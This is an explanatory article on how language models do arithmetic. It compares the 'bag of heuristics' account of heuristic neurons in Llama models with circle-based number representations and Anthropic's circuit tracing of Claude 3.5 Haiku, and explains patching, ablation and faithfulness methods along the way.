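# Explaining networks that compute with bags of heuristics rather than clean algorithms

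## What does it mean for a network to compute with a bag of heuristics?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows. Instead, training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are correct, so researchers have to look inside the trained network to find out how it produces them. Arithmetic is a common test case because the task is exact and people already know several good ways of doing it.

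Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the internals of four language models and concluded that the models do arithmetic using many simple rules whose effects combine to produce the right answer. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Other researchers describe language models that add by rotating numbers around circles, and there are two competing descriptions of small networks trained only on clock-style addition. Comparing these accounts requires some vocabulary and a few experimental methods, and the first step is to explain what it could mean for anything to add.

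### An algorithm, a table and a bag

An algorithm is one fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain. Column addition is an example. To add 14 and 23, a child adds the units (4 + 3 = 7, with nothing to carry), then the tens (1 + 2 = 3), and writes 37. The same steps work on numbers of any length, and the child doesn't need to have memorized 14 + 23.

Memorisation is the opposite of a clean algorithm. A memorised table stores the answer to each question separately, like a times table. Covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 takes 10,000 entries, and covering every pair from 0 to 999 takes a million. The table is no help with a pair it doesn't contain.

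A heuristic, in the sense that matters here, is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and raises the scores of the answers compatible with it. A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of such rules whose combined scores pick out the answer, though none suffices alone. Suppose that for 14 + 23 three rules apply, and each gives one point to every answer that fits it:

| Candidate | Result between 35 and 39 | Result is odd | Result ends in 7 | Score |
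|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 39 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 47 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is 37, although no rule singles it out. The order of the rules makes no difference, since points only add.

The network can apply each rule without computing the full sum, even though the rule mentions the result, because it depends only on a pattern in the input. The result is odd whenever exactly one of the two numbers is odd, it ends in 7 whenever the last digits are 4 and 3, and a rough estimate of size is enough to place it in the high thirties.

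The example also shows a problem for experimenters, which is that how much a rule seems to matter depends on which other rules are present. Every number ending in 7 is odd, so the oddness rule is superfluous here, and 37 still wins by two points to one if we delete it. If we delete the "ends in 7" rule instead, 37 ties with 35 and 39.

Nikankin and colleagues place their models "somewhere in the middle" between robust algorithm and memorisation, which fits because the rules are themselves memorised. But unlike an entry in a lookup table, which covers a single sum, a rule triggered by a first number ending in 4 and a second ending in 3 applies to a hundred sums among the numbers below 100. Over a finite range of inputs, a large enough bag of precise rules could be right every time. Its answers would then be the same as those of column addition, and we would have to examine the network's internal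 computation to tell the two apart.

### Inside a transformer

The language models in question are transformers, which first split text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a number. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Llama3-8B, the smaller Meta model at the centre of the heuristics study, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the prompt "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long. The model therefore receives 226 as one symbol rather than as three digits.

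The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it:

residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to one another. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

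Of the two terms that each layer adds, attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which reads the residual stream at the current or an earlier token and writes to the current one. In an addition problem, heads can carry information about both numbers to the "=" sign, where the network has to predict the answer. The MLP contains the neurons, typically four times as many as there are entries in the residual stream.

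After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities exponentially, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token three points higher is about twenty times as probable. Many small increases to one token's logit can therefore add up to a probability close to 1.

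Because of these additions, a bag of heuristics can literally add up scores for each answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the final vector is a sum and the step from vector to logits is linear, so the logit of "37" splits into separate contributions from the initial embedding, each head and each MLP. A rescaling step called normalisation complicates this split, but researchers commonly treat it as a constant when they calculate the contributions.

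### A neuron as a key and a value

An MLP's contribution splits further, into its neurons. Each neuron has two vectors. The model multiplies the residual stream by the first, the key, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation, a number that says how strongly the neuron's pattern is present. The neuron then adds its second vector, the value, to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. With x for the residual stream, k for a key, v for a value and g for the nonlinear function, the MLP computes

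MLP(x) = g(x · k₁) v₁ + g(x · k₂) v₂ + … ,

with one term for each neuron. A heuristic fits this form exactly: the key detects "last digits 4 and 3", and the value raises the logits of 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, developed this reading using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Some were shallow (fragments ending in "substitutes"), and others concerned meaning (fragments about television shows). The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, the token a value promoted most almost never matched the word that followed in the key's strongest example. In the upper layers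 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

They also found that a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it. Similarly, 37 wins in the invented example without a rule of its own.

Many researchers have doubted that the neuron is the right unit and have trained extra networks to find better ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give a reason for staying with neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meaningful patterns to line up with individual neurons during training. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, and one could rotate it without changing the model's behaviour.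 On a subject-verb agreement task, they found that about 200 neurons in a Llama model were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly.

The logit lens shows which tokens a neuron's value vector promotes. A model's last step converts a vector into one score, or logit, per token. The logit lens applies this step early, either to the residual stream partway through the model or to a single neuron's value vector. Nikankin and colleagues used it on a neuron that is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and found that its value vector raises the logits of the tokens in that range.

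The logit lens is an approximation. Lower layers may not use the same coding as the output, and Geva and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their poor match rates there. A neuron may also write something that only later layers use, in which case its top tokens mean little. Lincroft and colleagues gave a model a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and applied the logit lens to the twentieth-layer vector at the word "Tower". "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Yet when they copied that vector into a sentence about the Colosseum, the model completed the sentence with "Paris".

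### Testing causes by patching and ablation

That copying is called activation patching, and it tests a guess about what a component represents by measuring how the component affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the first prompt and save its internal activations, then run it on the second with one activation replaced by the saved one. They check whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat the test for each component of interest.

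The choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that track the language, while patching from the Louvre sentence locates those that handle the landmark. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues patched activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" into prompts such as "226 - 68 =". These prompts differ in both numbers and in the operator, so a strong effect could come from a component that handles any of them.

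Copying an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that passing one test does not imply passing the other.

Ablation removes a component's contribution without swapping in its activation from another prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Averaging over many addition prompts, for instance, keeps what the prompts have in common and removes information about the particular numbers in each one.

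With these tools researchers look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components that carries out a particular task. To check a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. The usual score is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is some measure of performance, often how far the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's, and m(nothing) is its value when every component is ablated. Suppose this difference is 8 in the intact model, 2 with every component ablated, and 7.4 with only the circuit running. Faithfulness is then (7.4 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.9. If m(nothing) were not subtracted, an empty circuit would score 2 / 8 = 0.25 instead of 0.

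In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain that faithfulness is 0 when the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model and 1 when it matches the intact one. They also complain that researchers often define it ad hoc. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for one type of misleading sentence with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that the circuit separated the two possible continuations more than three times as strongly as the whole model did. That can happen when the ablation also removes components that push against the favoured answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the score also depends on how one ablates, for instance on whether one removes whole components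 or single connections between them.

Arora and colleagues add a second score, completeness, which applies the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Even perfect scores only identify where the computation happens. The components of a faithful circuit for addition might be carrying digits, looking up stored sums or voting, and finding out which requires studying what each component responds to and what it writes.

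### Numbers as points on a circle

Some networks store numbers in a way that suggests geometry more than rules. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a clock face to introduce modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12 and each hour takes up 30 degrees. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 therefore ends at 300 + 90 = 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

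One can place any whole number n on a circle at the angle 360° × n / T, where the period T is the distance between consecutive numbers that land on the same spot. The frequency, 1/T, is the number of turns per unit step. A network stores the point as the cosine and sine of the angle, a pair researchers call a Fourier feature.

Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 59. They plotted the vectors the networks had learned for the numbers 0 to 58 along the two directions in which those vectors varied most. The numbers usually lay on a circle, though not always in counting order. Counting through all 59 numbers can go round the circle k times, so each step turns by an angle of 2πk/59 radians, which the paper calls the frequency and writes as w. On one circle k was 17, so each step turned about 104 degrees.

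If numbers are represented as angles on a circle, adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum, which determines the sum up to a multiple of the circle's period. On a circle of period 10, 14 sits at 144 degrees and 23 at 108 degrees. These add to 252 degrees, the position of 37 and every other number ending in 7. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock.

A circle of period 10 thus encodes only a number's last digit, and a circle of period 2 encodes only whether the number is odd or even. Two of the three invented rules for 14 + 23 could therefore take their input directly from circles. The rule about the range from 35 to 39 could not take its input from any one short circle, because numbers of very different size share every spot on it. Circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 also cannot distinguish 37 from 47, because both numbers land on the same spot of each circle.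 To choose between them, a network needs a circle whose period does not divide 10, or some separate record of magnitude. On a circle of period 4, for example, 37 lands where 1 does and 47 where 3 does.

### What hangs on the difference

The three ways of adding should lead to different successes and failures. Column addition, done without mistakes, gives the right answer even for new numbers. A table fails on any problem it doesn't contain. A bag of heuristics should generalise well to problems where several strong rules overlap, and badly where the rules are weak or none applies. Its wrong answers should be near misses, such as 47 instead of 37, which share most of the right answer's properties.

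Mueller and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on arithmetic with numbers of at most two digits, and it got 96 per cent of additions and 88 per cent of subtractions right. These errors rule out a flawlessly executed algorithm but not a poorly executed one, so error rates alone cannot show whether the model uses heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that if models rely on rules they learned early in training, improving their arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, not just adjustments to a finished model. They also note that human algorithms depend on separating a number into digits, which their models' tokens do not do. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

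A bag of heuristics also needs a different kind of explanation. To explain a network that runs column addition, one could state the steps, show which component performs each, and prove that the steps always work. A bag of heuristics has no such proof, so its explanation has to list the rules, state how strongly each affects the output, and measure over many inputs how often the rules together produce the right answer. The list depends on who compiles it, because Nikankin and colleagues concede that they defined their types of heuristic by patterns that humans can recognise.

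## How do heuristic neurons in a language model produce the answer to a sum?

In their 2025 ICLR study, Nikankin and colleagues narrowed their search in stages, from whole layers to single neurons. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on the larger Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They did no extra training on arithmetic because they wanted to see what ordinary language-model training produces.

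Every prompt had the form "226 - 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fits in one token. Division meant integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 counts as 11. The models' accuracy on these prompts, in per cent, varies a great deal:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
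| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

The division column makes the two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, look better than they are, because half of the permitted division problems have the answer 0. Their results therefore show how models that are mostly bad at arithmetic get some of it right, and the Llama results are stronger evidence.

### From the two numbers to the equals sign

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 prompts per operator that the model completes correctly and patched one component at a time. For "226 - 68 =" the right answer, r, is 158, and for the randomly chosen source prompt "21 + 17 =" the answer, r′, is 38. They scored each component by

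effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P\* the probability after it. Suppose a patch cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first fraction is then 2 and the second is 1, so the effect is 1.5. A component that does nothing for the task scores about 0.

Patching every MLP and attention head at every position reveals a fairly simple circuit for 226 − 68. The first MLP adds numerical information to each token. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226 but not 68, and another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68 but not 226. Three attention heads then copy this information to the "=" sign. The head in layer 16 copies from the first number, the one in layer 2 from the operator, and the one in layer 15 from the second number. The circuit worked just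 as well when the experimenters blocked all earlier information flow into those three positions, so each head seems to carry information about a single token and none about the sum. The MLPs in the second half of the network must therefore combine this information at the "=" sign.

The full circuit contains all the MLPs and very few heads. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needs twenty. The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 over the four operators and is lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

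To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe for every layer and token position. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a vector inside the model, in this case which of 1,000 numbers is the answer. The probes could recover the answer reliably only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. In those layers the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so they concluded that these MLPs write the answer, 158, into the residual stream.

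### Two hundred neurons in each layer

Nikankin and colleagues then repeated the patching on single neurons in the later layers and found that only a few had a large effect. For each operator, they kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, or 3,200 across 16 layers. Setting the rest to their average activation still gave high faithfulness. On average, any two operators share 54 per cent of the distinct neurons in their combined sets, so the researchers treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four circuits.

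These faithfulness scores are based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. If the right answer, 158, had a logit of 18 and 168 had a logit of 20, the ratio would be 0.9, although the model would answer 168. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the correct answers stay correct. The later knockout experiments are better evidence of how many do, because they measure accuracy directly.

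### The types of heuristic

For each important neuron, the researchers drew a map with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and coloured each cell by how strongly the neuron fires. Many maps showed obvious bands, stripes or grids, which the researchers sorted by eye into five types. Range, modulo and digit-pattern rules can apply either to one of the two numbers or to the result. The examples below all come from Llama3-8B.

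| Type | The neuron fires when | Example | Numbers it promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | a value lies in an interval | layer 31, sums between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Modulo | a value leaves a given remainder | layer 29, differences divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Digit pattern | the digits fit a template | layer 31, sums ending in 64 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | layer 30, a number minus itself | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
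| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated values | layer 24, quotients 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

The types overlap, so one neuron can match several rules. The neuron in the first row also fits the rules "sum between 250 and 300" and "tens digit is 5". The ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259.

The more important division is between direct and indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic fires for a pattern that involves both numbers, and its value vector raises the logits of matching answers. For example, the neuron described earlier that is active for differences between 150 and 180 raises the logits of 158 and nearby numbers on 226 − 68. Within that range, a neuron for results ending in 8 would raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178, and one for a tens digit of 5 would raise 158 above the other two.

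An indirect heuristic responds to a single number, and the tokens it promotes often make no sense as answers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires when the operands are small, but the numbers it promotes most are 922, 169, 322 and 258, which are unrelated to small operands. Nikankin and colleagues interpret such neurons as producing features that later layers use. This makes "bag" a slightly loose description, because the direct heuristics can add to the logits in any order, but an indirect heuristic has to come before the neurons that depend on it. The computation therefore takes at least two steps. The study does not trace which later neurons use the output of which earlier ones.

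### Matching a neuron to a rule

Sorting 3,200 neurons per operator by eye was impractical, so the researchers automated it. The procedure takes one neuron and one rule at a time.

1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of numbers.
2. If the rule is a direct heuristic, use the logit lens to find how much the neuron's value vector promotes the correct answer to each problem, and multiply the activation by that amount.
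3. List all the problems to which the rule applies, and call their number k.
4. List the k problems on which the neuron scores highest.
5. Divide the number of problems on both lists by k. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron counts as an instance of the rule.

Among the 45,451 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative result, 4,216 satisfy the rule "result between 150 and 180". A neuron matches this rule if at least 60 per cent (2,530) of the 4,216 problems that activate it most also satisfy the rule. A neuron unrelated to the size of the result would reach about 9 per cent by chance, so the 60 per cent threshold is demanding.

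The standard is much looser for broad rules. The first number is even in half of all the subtractions, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 50 per cent, and a modest leaning towards even numbers would take it past the 0.6 threshold. The procedure also tests each neuron against many rules, with 83 of the modulo type alone for each of the two numbers and the result. There is no independent record of what each neuron does, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting matches by hand and balancing false positives against false negatives.

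This procedure matched 91 per cent of the top neurons for each operator to at least one rule, so most of the important neurons show some pattern a person would recognise. This does not mean that the rules describe 91 per cent of the computation, because a neuron can count as a match while disagreeing with its rule on up to 40 per cent of the relevant problems.

### Removing heuristics

Two knockout experiments tested whether the labels predict anything about the model's behaviour. In one, the researchers removed one heuristic type at a time by setting the activations of all its neurons to zero. For each heuristic, they sampled 200 prompts that the model had solved correctly, 100 to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it doesn't. For the heuristic "first number even", the prompt "226 - 68 =" belongs in the first group.

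For most heuristics, removal reduced accuracy more on the prompts that match the heuristic's rule than on other prompts. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by 29 points on average, from 95 to about 66 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still answers so many of them correctly. Some neurons don't fire on every problem their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on the problems they miss. Several other heuristics also push up the right answer on each prompt, and this kind of redundancy complicates ablation experiments in general.

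The second experiment allowed for this by removing several heuristics at once, chosen separately for each prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, the researchers listed every rule that applies to the prompt and its answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a fixed number. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, picked at random from heuristics that do not apply to the prompt. Targeted removal reduced accuracy much more than the control in all four models, and the effect was strongest in the two Llama models.

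This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers predicted which neurons a particular sum needs from only the numbers and the rule labels. However, they chose the targeted neurons for their high matching scores and the control neurons at random, so some of the gap might exist because neurons with clean patterns matter more in general.

### Why some sums go wrong

A model that uses a bag of heuristics might get a sum wrong because too few rules apply to the problem, or because the rules that apply don't promote the right answer strongly enough. To find out which, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong.

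The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average than the successful ones, so a shortage of rules does not explain the wrong answers. The researchers also added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the right answer, using each neuron's actual activation on the prompt. This total was slightly higher for the successful prompts. The failures therefore seem to involve neurons that should help but fire weakly or promote the right token only a little.

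The difference is slight and the sample is small, so this is only a tendency and doesn't explain any particular mistake. The analysis also leaves out how much the heuristics support the wrong answer, which matters as much to an error as how much they support the right one.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained simple probes on a model's internal activations during three-digit additions and could decode both the number the model was about to give and the correct sum, even when the two differed. From the same activations, they could predict with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the model would be right. This fits the idea that the correct answer can be available inside the model and still be outweighed in the final output. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

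### Heuristics during training

A model might start out with some other method, perhaps a cleaner one, that the heuristics later displace. Nikankin and colleagues checked this on Pythia-6.9B because its developers released copies of the model saved throughout training. They looked at the final version, after 143,000 training steps, and at earlier versions every 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest with reasonable arithmetic performance.

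The heuristics built up gradually, as a steadily larger share of the final model's heuristic neurons took on their final roles over training. Some other neurons acted as heuristics for a while and then stopped, but they mattered less. On average, the neurons that kept their roles to the end accounted for 79 per cent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at each stage. The researchers also repeated the prompt-by-prompt knockout on every version of the model. Each time, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched the prompt brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons lowered it far less.

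"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that Pythia is unlikely to have used a separate algorithm during the part of training examined. But the experiment begins at step 23,000, so the model could have used a different method before then and dropped it. Pythia also gets only 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right at the end of training. Since the knockouts used only correctly solved prompts, the finding applies only to the limited set of problems the model can solve.

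### The same sum in symbols, code and words

All of these prompts used bare symbols. If the heuristics are memorised patterns, a model might have learned one set for "226 - 68 =", another for a line of Python and a third for a story about someone spending 68 dollars. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* on three Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. The format of a problem did affect performance. Llama-3-8B solved 97 per cent of their multiplication problems when they appeared as code, 75 per cent as symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. The smallest model solved 73 per cent in code and 21 per cent in symbols.

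Researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect, separately for each format and operator. They picked 2,000 candidates per layer with a fast gradient-based approximation, then patched each one individually to measure its exact effect. They called a neuron shared if it ranked near the top in all three formats. The three lists overlapped most when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less as the lists grew longer. This suggests that a small set of neurons is common to all three formats, with more specialised neurons ranked lower. Linear probes first recovered the answer with more than 50 per cent accuracy at the same layer in all three formats, which was layer 19 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

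To test whether the shared neurons were sufficient, they then set every other neuron in the later MLPs to its average. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when they drew the shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it rose more slowly as they included more neurons. To test whether the shared neurons were also necessary, they ablated only those neurons, and faithfulness fell quickly. Ablating random sets of the same size had little effect.

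Both tests left attention and all the earlier layers untouched, as Naganna and colleagues acknowledge, and they claim necessity and sufficiency only within the later MLPs. The keep-only score therefore does not start from zero, because its baseline is a model with every head and every MLP neuron ablated, while the tested circuit keeps all its heads and its first 16 layers however few shared neurons it has. This makes the comparison with random neurons more informative than the score itself, and the shared neurons do much better than random ones.

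Copying neuron activations between problem formats can correct a model's arithmetic errors. One experiment used problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, up to 600 for each direction of transfer. It copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With the shared set drawn from the top 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. For division it corrected about 90 per cent when the activations came from word problems, but the results were erratic when they came from code. Copying the activations of an equal number of randomly selected neurons corrected almost nothing.

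Naganna and colleagues infer that a model fails in one format because shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit. The experiment supports part of this. Suppose a model gets 7 × 23 right in code and wrong in symbols, and neuron activations are copied from the code run into the symbol run. Many of the copied neurons are direct heuristics, which raise the logits of particular answers, so copying them carries over much of the answer 161. If the symbol run then outputs 161, the model's last layers must treat those neurons the same way in both formats. But this does not show what caused the original error. For example, the attention heads might have delivered bad information to neurons that work correctly, and copying the activations would hide that fault.

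Naganna and colleagues' design includes a control with mismatched numbers, which copies activations from a successful run on a different problem, say 9 × 14. If the symbol run then answered 126, the neurons would be carrying a specific result. If it answered 161, they would be carrying something more general, such as a signal to multiply. The paper discusses results only for the matched and random conditions, so this question remains open. The random control is weak because most neurons in these layers have little to do with arithmetic, so nobody would expect them to correct the answer.

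They also ran the matching procedure on the shared neurons in each format. On average, only 30.6 per cent of these neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, ranging from 54 per cent for addition to 20 per cent for multiplication. Partial agreement was higher. For any two formats, about 75 per cent of the types a neuron had in either format appeared in both. These figures are well above chance, although randomly shuffled labels would give a partial agreement of 57 per cent for multiplication. So the same neurons serve all three formats, but the heuristic types assigned to each neuron vary more between formats than its importance does.

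Sharing may weaken further when the problem is an image rather than text. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied additions and subtractions in Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts both text and images. For each kind of input they learned a small set of directions in the residual stream such that swapping the values along them between two prompts also swaps the answers. When they used the directions learned from text on images of the same operation, or the reverse, they got 53.2 per cent of the effect on average. After they rotated and rescaled the directions to fit, the figure rose to 91.4 per cent. The numbers therefore have a similar arrangement for text and images but lie along different directions. The experiment did not examine single neurons, but a neuron that detects a number along the text directions would not automatically detect the same number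 in a picture.

### How much depends on the chosen categories

Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into hand-picked categories, and they suggest that a method free of human bias would do better. About 9 per cent of the top neurons matched no category, and their maps showed no pattern a person could name. These neurons still matter to the answer, and may follow rules that nobody thought to include. The unlabelled share was larger among the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues examined in Llama-3-8B, where 190 of 784 had no label for addition and 344 of 768 had none for division.

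Labels can also be too coarse. The labelling procedure tested only certain intervals, so a neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 is labelled "100 to 200". The layer-29 neuron is labelled "differences divisible by 8", but the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16. Multi-result labels, which apply only to division, are weaker still. The procedure picks their set of values from the answers the neuron already promotes, so the label is almost guaranteed to fit.

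An independent search suggests that some of the categories are nevertheless real. Arora and colleagues estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the output on 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. They looked for neurons whose contribution separated sums with a particular last digit, such as 7, from all the others, and scored the separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found at least one neuron scoring 0.9 or better, and a few scored above 0.99.

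As a check, Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track remainders on division by each number from 2 to 9. They found one neuron for odd and even sums and one for divisibility by 5. For 3, 7 and 9 the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, about what chance would give, which suggests that the search does not find patterns everywhere. The result supports the last-digit rules and gives some reason to doubt that remainders on division by 3 or 7 play much part in addition, although the modulo type allows for them. The evidence for the tens digit was less clear. Many neurons correlated with it, but their maps were noisy, and Arora and colleagues suspect that these neurons track the approximate size of the sum instead.

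The same neurons also have roles outside arithmetic. One neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 has an automatically generated description about years in passages on American presidents and historical timelines. Calling it a heuristic for sums ending in 7 describes only its behaviour on arithmetic prompts.

The heuristics may also be more organized than the word "unordered" suggests. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that many heuristic neurons are pieces of circuits that each handle one digit position. A neuron for results that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5 would belong to the circuit for the units digit, and one for results between 200 and 290 would belong to a circuit for the higher digits. Their evidence is a small, exploratory look at neurons from their own digit analysis, many of which showed the same patterns as the heuristics. The knockout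 experiments cannot rule out this proposal, because removing the neurons for one digit would damage the matching sums whether those neurons were independent rules or parts of a larger procedure.

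## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 along parallel pathways?

Telling independent rules from parts of a larger procedure requires knowing how a model's components connect. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing these connections. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Both papers report that when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of components estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two together produce 95.

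### Replacing neurons with features

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to both sums ending in 7 and years in passages about American presidents. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over several of them. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLPs with a much larger set of units called features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features across all layers, and on average only 235 are active at each token.

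A feature resembles a neuron in that it has a key, which it compares with the residual stream at one layer. It is active only if the match exceeds a threshold. A neuron writes a single value vector at its own layer, but a feature has a separate value vector for its own layer and for every later one. The transcoder's prediction for the MLP output at layer L is therefore

predicted output at L = sum, over all features in layers up to L, of (activation × value vector for layer L)

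The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs while using few features at once. The Haiku transcoder has a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token position. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but including them shows how much of the computation is unexplained. The researchers also copy the attention patterns, meaning which tokens each head reads from, and hold them fixed.

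With these corrections the replacement gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This is true by construction, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way inside. The benefit of the replacement is that features now affect each other linearly. The input to any feature is a sum of contributions, one from each earlier node, and

contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

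An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so they group those with similar roles by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers test it by changing a group of features in the real model and checking whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts. They usually set each feature to the negative of its original value, because setting it to zero often has too little effect on the answer. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism they represent.

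### Ten thousand sums on a grid

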